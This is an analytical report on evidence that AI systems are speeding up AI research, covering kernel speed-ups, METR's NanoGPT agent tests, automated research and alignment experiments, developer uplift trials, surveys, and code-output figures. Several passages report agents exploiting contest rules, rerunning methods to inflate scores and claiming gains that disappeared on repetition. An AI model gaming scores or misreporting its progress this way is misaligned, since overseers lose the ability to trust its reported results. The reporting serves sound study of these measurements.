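Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to speed up one of the kernels for training Gemini, its family of language models. According to the company's 2025 technical report, the kernel's average speed-up was 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

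A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time (1 − 1/1.23). If this shortened the whole training run by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3 per cent of the run. In a 100-day run, the kernel's time would have fallen from 5.3 days to 4.3, cutting the total to 99 days. Each 1 per cent of extra speed in the kernel made training only about 0.05 per cent faster. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have left a run of almost 95 days.

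Gemini models generate the proposals in AlphaEvolve, so Gemini helped to shorten the training of its own successors. This feedback loop is weak. If the company spent the saved day on more training, the 1 per cent gain in efficiency would be worth about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, by the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues. Around 15 gains of this size would add one point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

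AlphaEvolve may well find 15 such gains, and they would be valuable to a company that spends heavily on training, but each would be bounded. Progress would accelerate only if the model that benefited from the first 15 found the next 15 in less time, even though those would be harder to find.

### What remains to be gained in code that people have already optimised

How impressive a speed-up looks also depends on how much room there was for improvement. Anthropic acknowledges this about the test on which its models' average speed-up rose from 3 times to 52 times. In a July study, METR (2026) tested agents on code that people had already spent two years improving.

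The code comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced the training method Muon. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight chips as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) reported in an earlier note that, by then, AI agents had set four of the recent records.

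METR tried to find an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. This is the crossing point from the apple-picking model, measured on a real problem. To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contestants. Based on their answers, each 1 per cent gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

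Six models then started from the record of March 2026, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and most of the money went on experiments. All of them seemed to make progress at first, but when METR reran each solution more than 40 times, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 had gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, and their expenditure horizons were $2,300 and $3,300 respectively.

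At the wage METR used, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, or about three working days. That is less than the week and the month that Cunningham and Shetty had loosely suggested for other optimisation problems. The dollar figures are uncertain because they depend on how much it costs people to gain 1 per cent. If it cost $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would shrink to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would grow to $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, because it couldn't count the hours that contestants spent reading and talking about ideas. If so, the true horizons are longer.

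The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and would have accepted about 70 per cent of them. Those changes accounted for roughly 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, so the useful gains were about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent respectively. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's reworking of how the program loads its data, but called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs". Some changes exploited the rules, for instance by stopping training at the first check that happened to reach the target.

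METR also found some evidence that favours a strong loop. As contestants cut the training time from three minutes to a minute and a half, each further 1 per cent reduction took about the same amount of human labour. In the Jones equation this means β is close to zero, so improvements hardly get harder to find. If β were zero, even weak feedback from efficiency to research effort would make progress accelerate.

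METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the contest's history supports that doubt. In the first 18 records, each 1 per cent had cost only about $200, less than a tenth of the later price. Contestants were then mostly importing techniques from elsewhere, and nobody has counted the work of inventing them. Progress on NanoGPT also produces almost no feedback, because a faster way to train a tiny model doesn't make Opus 4.8 any better at research unless the idea also works in much larger runs, as Muon did.

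### What a rising score shows

Newer models did better than older ones both on NanoGPT and on Anthropic's test. The gains on Anthropic's test don't show compounding, because every model starts from the same code. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, started from that code rather than from the version Opus 4 had made three times faster.

The series shows that newer models contribute more to this kind of work. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, this is evidence about how research effort responds to capability. The series has no data on the rest of the loop, in which research by one model raises the capability of the next.

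A company whose models improved only through human work and extra chips could record the same rise. To rule out that explanation, someone would have to measure how much worse Mythos Preview would have been without the contributions of earlier Claude models.

High scores can mislead in other ways. Contestants made NanoGPT training about 33 times faster, and Opus 4.8 then gained a further 1.5 per cent on the resulting code. This isn't a controlled comparison, because Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are different models and the two tests use different code. But it suggests that speedups of tens of times are possible mainly on code that has had little previous optimization. Models can also score well by remembering answers. When METR started some agents from a much older NanoGPT record, it found that the agents' training data had contained later improvements.

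Large searches over training code can still beat people on a set task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers a search by the company Prime Intellect whose agents reportedly exceeded its human baseline on NanoGPT. It also covers Andrej Karpathy's "autoresearch", in which an agent makes successive small changes to a small model's training code and a fixed measure scores each trial. In both, people chose the goal and the measure in advance.

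### Questions without a score

Much research has no such measure. Someone has to decide which hypotheses are worth testing and what evidence would settle them, and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work using the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given an unfamiliar kind of data.

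For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments and full web access to write a paper fit for a top conference. The researchers who had worked on the same question for months then graded the paper as they would any submission.

The graders rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the other got a 1. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Both graders also found the writing very hard to follow.

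The agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and needed almost no technical help, so engineering wasn't the problem. In a survey before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and resembled those the human researchers had started with.

The problems began afterwards, when the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, based on small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could request AI reviews of their drafts. The built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they never started over, and each finished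 with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

An AI reviewer that recognises bad research could provide the missing score, and a company could then train models to score well. Kirgis and colleagues see this possibility but can't tell whether their reviewer was good enough, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

In the same project, the researchers tried to have one AI system improve another. After some pilot runs, they gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to fix the instructions and code around the research agent. It made broad changes based on a single run and switched rules back and forth, but these changes did not seem to address the underlying problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine does similar work with a much older model, but it can test every change on dozens of tasks and keep many alternatives, whereas Fable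 5 had no easy way to find out whether a change had helped.

The sample was small, at two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Still, a repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, although that agent ran out of money in just over two days.

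The result may not last. Runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning had gone much worse, which suggests that this kind of work improves as models do. Anthropic had also restricted Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so the experiment didn't test the company's strongest model as a researcher. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress depends on questions like these and how much on long series of measurable improvements.

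### The same model with a score to climb

Opus 4.8 did far better when each attempt received a numerical score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave it ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). An earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), gives the motive for such work. If models speed up the development of their successors, research on keeping those successors safe has to speed up too.

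For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a shared survey of the literature, propose a training method and spend about 30 minutes training the small model on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks. The agent then posted its method and score to a forum, where the others could copy and extend the method.

In all ten searches, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

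On the same measure, ideas from human researchers closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each on a proposal, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had made proposals. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

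The fixes may also have reduced the models' capabilities, although Anthropic says in its summary that they didn't. In the detailed results, the small models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost ability would catch a collapse, but it lets through even noticeable drops if they are smaller than about 11 to 13 points, because it uses too few questions to tell them from chance.

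Most of the methods weren't new either. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' proposals followed a single published approach. A NeurIPS reviewer looking for originality might also have rejected them, although an AI judge rated the human ideas as no more novel. So the two studies are consistent. The same model can search quickly through known techniques when a reliable score guides it, but it struggles when it has to judge for itself whether it is making progress.

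Choosing methods by their scores also rewards luck. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score. METR's agents reported progress that disappeared on repetition. A self-improvement loop that relied on such scores would build each new system partly on gains that were not real.

Within a search, later attempts benefited from earlier ones. In a test on sycophancy, removing the forum lowered the final score from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent of the possible improvement, though each figure comes from a single run. Results accumulated, as they do in AlphaEvolve's database, but the agents were the same Opus 4.8 throughout, and the small models they improved took no part in the research.

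In another trial, which came closer to a model building its successor, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI score 156) work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 (ECI score 158). Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only around 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full programme of alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

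A weaker model can therefore help improve a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was only allowed to create data, and the final score came from the same audit it had been optimising for. It improved Opus 4.8's behaviour but not its research ability, so the gain gives no reason to expect a faster next round. Chen and colleagues expect this kind of progress to slow down. The more serious failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case each trial would take days instead of half an hour.

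### Several generations on the same chips

No model in these experiments built a better model that went on to build the next one. Kirgis and colleagues mention OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. They add that this contribution doesn't appear in the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models. Even if the announcement is accurate, GPT-5.6 Sol helped train a smaller model, which is unlikely to take over the research.

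A proper test would give one model a fixed allotment of chips, time and human help, and ask it to build a successor. The successor would get the same allotment to build the third model, and so on for four or five generations. In a second set of runs, the first model would do the research in every round, with access to all the improvements found so far. Zhang and colleagues made the same comparison when they had their first agent carry out every change.

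With invented numbers for the gain in algorithmic efficiency, three rounds might go like this.

| Who does the research | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first model, every time | 40% | 28% | 20% | 2.2 times |
| Each new model, with weak feedback | 40% | 33% | 27% | 2.4 times |
| Each new model, with strong feedback | 40% | 48% | 58% | 3.3 times |

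With either weak or strong feedback, the newer models find more improvements than the first model would have found in their place, but the gains grow from round to round only with strong feedback. The Darwin Gödel Machine showed that improved agents do better than a fixed one, but that is true in both of the lower rows of the table, so it doesn't establish which kind of feedback is present. Even in the bottom row, the growth could be temporary, so three generations might not be enough to show that a loop is self-sustaining.

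The experiment would be expensive because it is hard to run with small models. A model as small as NanoGPT trains in two minutes but can't do research, and one that can takes far longer to train. Each version of the experiment would also need several repeats and a final test that none of the models could access or optimise for. Otherwise, noise and lucky scores would hide the difference between weak and strong feedback.

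A cheaper version would start every generation from the same pre-trained model and repeat only the later training. Each generation would prepare the data and methods for the next, much as Sonnet 5 did for Opus 4.8, but with the goal of improving skill at AI research. If a round took 60 hours, five would fit into two weeks. The shared starting point would limit how far the models could improve, and the result might not carry over to pre-training, where testing a change takes much longer.

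## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

In AI companies, people still do most research together with AI systems, so experiments with agents working alone miss much of what AI contributes. Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than without it. It is the nearest measurable stand-in for how research effort responds to AI capability, which is the least known link in the loop. It is an imperfect stand-in because research effort also includes chips, and faster individuals don't always make a faster organisation.

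People also mean different things by uplift. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes several meanings of "4x". It can mean that AI is worth as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. It can mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which helps less. Or it can mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which may be true even if much of that work was hardly worth doing.

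For example, a researcher might spend 36 hours of a week on ordinary work at the usual pace and 4 hours using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the researcher worked 3.9 times as fast. But if the website matters little, AI barely changed the value of the week's work. METR uses a similar example to explain why it asks about value as well as speed.

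### Two trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, each developer chose tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do list, and the group's tasks totalled 246. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

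Developers in the trial took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. According to the trial's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they had actually worked 0.84 times as fast. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would cut the time by nearly 40 per cent.

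The slowdown held up under several checks. Second Thoughts notes that screen recordings gave similar times to the developers' own reports, and that the effect didn't fade as the novelty wore off. Developers left only 13 tasks unfinished, split about evenly between the two conditions. Those who used AI as they normally would were slowed less than those who were experimenting with it, but they still didn't save any time. The tools are now out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models, but it still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all.

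METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

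METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9.6 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and about 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to about 81, a saving of a third. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 4 per cent. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, but in this example a fifth of the tasks account for over 90 per cent of the time saved.

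METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, starts from an overall speed-up of 6 per cent and reaches about 20 per cent using assumptions that deliberately favour high speed-ups.

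METR is considering alternatives, including shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The last option would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up.

An easier method is to look at what people did with AI and estimate how long it would have taken without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to do this for 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. These figures cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code, including work they might never have done by hand, so they are closer to an upper bound than to an estimate of uplift.

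### What people report

METR surveyed technical workers between February and April 2026, asking them directly about the value of AI in their work. It kept 349 of 359 responses and published the results in May. The sample included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, so most respondents weren't building frontier models.

Survey respondents estimated AI's effect on the value of their work in three ways: how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The median answers put the value of their work with AI at 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI, while the median answer for speed was 3 times. The time and fraction questions should have produced nearly the same answer, but the results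 differed noticeably, so even the value estimates depend on wording.

Asked the same question about three dates, the median respondent recalled an uplift of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The recalled figure roughly matches what developers in the first trial believed at the time, although AI was actually slowing them down.

Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to over-correct. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value.

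Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times. In a 2025 survey, employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and reported a 50 per cent gain in productivity. They said they wouldn't have done 27 per cent of the Claude-assisted work otherwise.

Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Their estimates of the uplift ranged from 1.3 to 8 times, with a median of 2. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on this survey when it judged that the model couldn't easily replace entry-level researchers. In its original review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated R&D was very low but thought the survey provided little evidence for this. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a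 "no".

The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked how much output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude work like the unneeded website, but respondents may not have followed it strictly. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys often think of the tasks they do now, including low-value ones they took on because AI made them easy. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower but calls the overall claim plausible.

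A Redwood Research essay objects that Anthropic never made clear what it meant by productivity, and guesses that AI helped about as much as making staff work 1.55 times faster. To convert this into the pace of research, the essay raises 1.55 to the power 0.55 and gives the remaining weight to experiment compute. It then assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest.

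With these assumptions, a fourfold staff speed-up would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster, and a 1.55-fold speed-up would make it only about 1.2 times faster. The essay also considers powers of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the effect of a fourfold speed-up between 1.3 and 2.1 times. So even a survey that measured staff speed-ups perfectly would leave much of the effect on progress unknown.

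Self-reported uplift kept rising during 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic's staff were estimating a twelvefold uplift in informal Slack polls, and that METR, in a later investigation, treated these polls as very weak evidence.

### From more code to more software

Records of developers' output don't depend on memory, which can be faulty. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a shared project.

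Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month before the target and 44.3 by April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But that increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. He and his colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that output rose to 1.46 times its previous level with AI. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use.

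The developers didn't seem to be splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and feature and bug-fix requests increased more than maintenance requests. AI helped much less in older projects. Adopting it raised output by 44 per cent in projects created since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones.

Checking the extra code became a bottleneck. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no obvious collapse in quality, but He and colleagues couldn't measure how much the added code accomplished.

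Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. After developers had adopted all the types of tool in the study, their output had risen as follows:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
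|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain in code had disappeared by the time software reached users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. This makes the two strong complements, so the steps that AI didn't speed up limited the overall gain in these real projects. The researchers also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the apps' first three months.

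Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, since a release can contain more improvements than before, and AI research produces experiments and trained models as well as software. But the pattern is a reason not to treat a rise in code as an equal rise in research.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. It considers this almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the figure still implies an uplift of more than two for its researchers. With M for the increase in code and β for the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, his simplest model is:

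uplift = M^β

If researchers spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. In the model, AI helps only with code.

It also assumes that coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of one. Kwa shows that changing this assumption hardly affects the answer, as long as researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

| Elasticity between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
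|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If coding and other research work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so coding would have to speed up enormously to produce eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The two effects nearly cancel for an increase of about eightfold.

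The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at 0.5 mainly because people he asked found that reasonable. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, the uplift would be 2, and if they had spent a quarter, it would be about 1.7.

In the model, a new line of code is also worth as much as an old one. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines (interval 1.2 to 2.6) on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by the same factor, the company's useful output rose only 4.4-fold, and Kwa's simplest model gives an uplift of about 2.1. Nate Rush, also at METR, suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as long for the same function, and that about half of it may have very little value. Useful output would then have risen about 2.7-fold instead of eightfold, and the uplift would be about 1.6.

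Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. This answers the worry about length well but not the worry about value, because people may write more unimportant code as code becomes easier to produce. The figure also covers everyone who contributes code, including people working on products. If the increase is mostly among people working on products, the figure is weaker evidence about research.

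The GitHub data offer a rough check on the formula. With β at 0.5, a 17.3-fold increase in code implies an uplift of about 4.2, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. A β of about 0.09 would match the releases, and at that value eight times the code would mean an uplift of only 1.2. Researchers at Anthropic probably get more from their extra code than the average GitHub developer does, and the number of releases may not reflect all the value of added code. Still, the formula can greatly overestimate uplift when much of the added code is of little use.

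The low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found raises the same doubt. It isn't quite the quantity in Kwa's model, but if it were, producing eight times the code would require coding to be about 270 times faster, with researchers spending only 1.5 per cent of their time coding. Kwa rejects such cases as implausible and infers that the elasticity must be at least 0.5. Alternatively, the elasticity may be low and people may produce more code than is best for research.

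The model leaves out reading, planning and analysis, which AI might also speed up. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. An uplift above two at Anthropic is therefore plausible, but the amount of code alone isn't enough to establish it.

### Whether better models keep adding to uplift

All of these figures describe how much AI helps at a particular time, but whether a loop compounds depends on how much more the next model adds. A laboratory with an uplift of 4 gets far more from AI than one with an uplift of 1.2. But if the next model leaves the first laboratory at 4 and raises the second to 1.5, only the second gains research effort from the better model.

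Several of the studies contain at least two points in time or two generations of tools, so they give some evidence of this change.

| Evidence | Earlier uplift | Later uplift | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trials, first against returning developers | 0.84 (early 2025) | 1.22 (late 2025) | 1.5 times |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.3 (March 2025) | 2 (March 2026) | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | 1.5 (2025) | 4 (March 2026) | 2.7 times |
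| Kwa's formula applied to merged code | 1.6 (end of 2025) | 2.8 (second quarter of 2026) | 1.8 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, commits | 1.4 (autocomplete) | 2.8 (all tools) | 2 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 1.1 (autocomplete) | 1.3 (all tools) | 1.2 times |

METR's trials and its survey give different estimates of how much AI speeds up work, but nearly the same growth in that speedup. If people overestimate AI's help by a similar factor each year, the error cancels when one year's estimate is divided by another's. The agreement could also be luck, because the growth measured by the trials is uncertain. If the two trials are treated as independent, the speedup could have grown by a factor of anywhere from about 1.05 to 2 between them, and only some of the original developers returned.

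Growth of 1.5 times in a year would be well below what a self-sustaining loop needs. If the models that METR's respondents used improved by 12 to 16 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between the two dates, roughly as much as Anthropic's models did, uplift rose by about 3 per cent per point. The earlier calculation from the fourfold staff estimate gave 9 per cent, and a self-sustaining loop needs 15 per cent if r is 1. But most of these respondents worked outside frontier laboratories, and better models may add more inside them.

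The higher growth in Anthropic's surveys is hard to interpret because the questions and respondents changed between surveys. The code figures, which use a consistent measure, rose sharply in early 2026, when Mythos Preview arrived, and by less the following quarter. By Kwa's formula, uplift grew about 52 per cent in the first of those quarters and 17 per cent in the second. The formula's problems with low-value code also affect these growth rates, especially if the value of each added line was falling.

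Demirer and colleagues come closest to using one method to measure how much each generation of AI contributes, but they compare types of tool, from autocomplete to unsupervised agents. A better model inside the same tool might add more or less than the move from one type of tool to the next.

Gains from experience with the tools can also be mistaken for gains from a better model. He and colleagues found that output rose when developers first adopted AI and kept rising as they used it more, with the later rise accounting for most of the gain. When they tried to separate the effects of three model releases, a made-up release in August 2025, when there was no real one, appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. They doubt that records of which model each developer used would solve the problem, because people switched models gradually while also using AI more. The randomised trial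 of older and newer models suggested earlier could separate the effect of experience from that of the model, but none of these studies included one.

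## Measurements inside AI companies and of the pace of progress

A trial can measure how much faster one person works with AI, but not how much of a company's research AI carries out or how fast that company's models are improving. AI companies hold most of the records on both questions and usually do the measuring themselves.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. The amount of code per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting lines for engineers to paste in, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Given the timing, AI probably caused the increase, but some of the extra code may add little to research.

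In September 2026, Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", though still under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models made the ratings, so the percentages could be inaccurate, but a constant bias would be unlikely to produce so steep a rise.

OpenAI's figure is also self-reported. The company says the share of its research compute used to run its coding models rose 100-fold in six months. That share measures how much OpenAI uses AI labour, not what the labour achieves.

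These shares don't measure how much Claude speeds up a laboratory's work. If staff hand 26 per cent of their work to Claude and spend the time they save on the rest, they get through about 1.35 times as much (1 ÷ 0.74). But if Claude's 26 per cent consists of experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run, the laboratory may have gained very little. The speed-up could also be well above 1.35, because Claude may help a great deal with the other 74 per cent without leading it.

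Anthropic's index also can't keep growing as a speed-up can, because it is a share. It rose at least 26-fold in six months, but a further fourfold rise would take it past 100 per cent. Finding out whether AI research has sped up requires measuring the pace of progress itself.

### How a new method can change the pace

An Epoch AI analysis using data up to December 2025 found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. The faster growth began well before AI agents did much research.

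Epoch AI separately fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress since 2023 and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. One candidate was a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but a pair of straight lines predicted best across the three measures. One line was for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the other was for all other models. The line for reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as steeply as the other.

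For example, ordinary models might gain 6 points a year, while reasoning models start 4 points higher and gain 15 points a year. Anyone tracking only the best score would see progress accelerate sharply as reasoning models took the lead. But each type of model improves at a constant rate, so the pace would be constant again after the changeover. A new method can therefore cause both a jump in scores and a lasting change of pace without any feedback from AI to AI research.

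The best score in the industry can also accelerate when no single company's progress does. If one company starts at 30 points and gains 10 a year, while another starts at zero and gains 20, the second takes the lead after three years, and the best score then rises twice as fast as before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raises a similar problem with revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew at an 81-fold annualised rate in the first three months of 2026, and total AI revenue grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its longer-term rate of about tenfold a year once it has no more market share to take from OpenAI.

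Following a single company avoids this problem, but one unusual model can still distort the trend. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains behind the jump to human research. Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about 1 point above the line.

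Much of the work on Opus 4.7 may have been done before Mythos Preview was available to help, and Opus 4.7 was not meant to be Anthropic's most capable model, so some readers were wrong to conclude from its result that Mythos Preview hadn't sped up the company's research. But with only these two results, nobody could tell whether Anthropic was now progressing at a faster rate or had jumped once and gone back to its old pace.

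### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released could help settle that question. METR examined the company's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, the history of its algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcounts, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and internal forecasts. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

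Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, which it did mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

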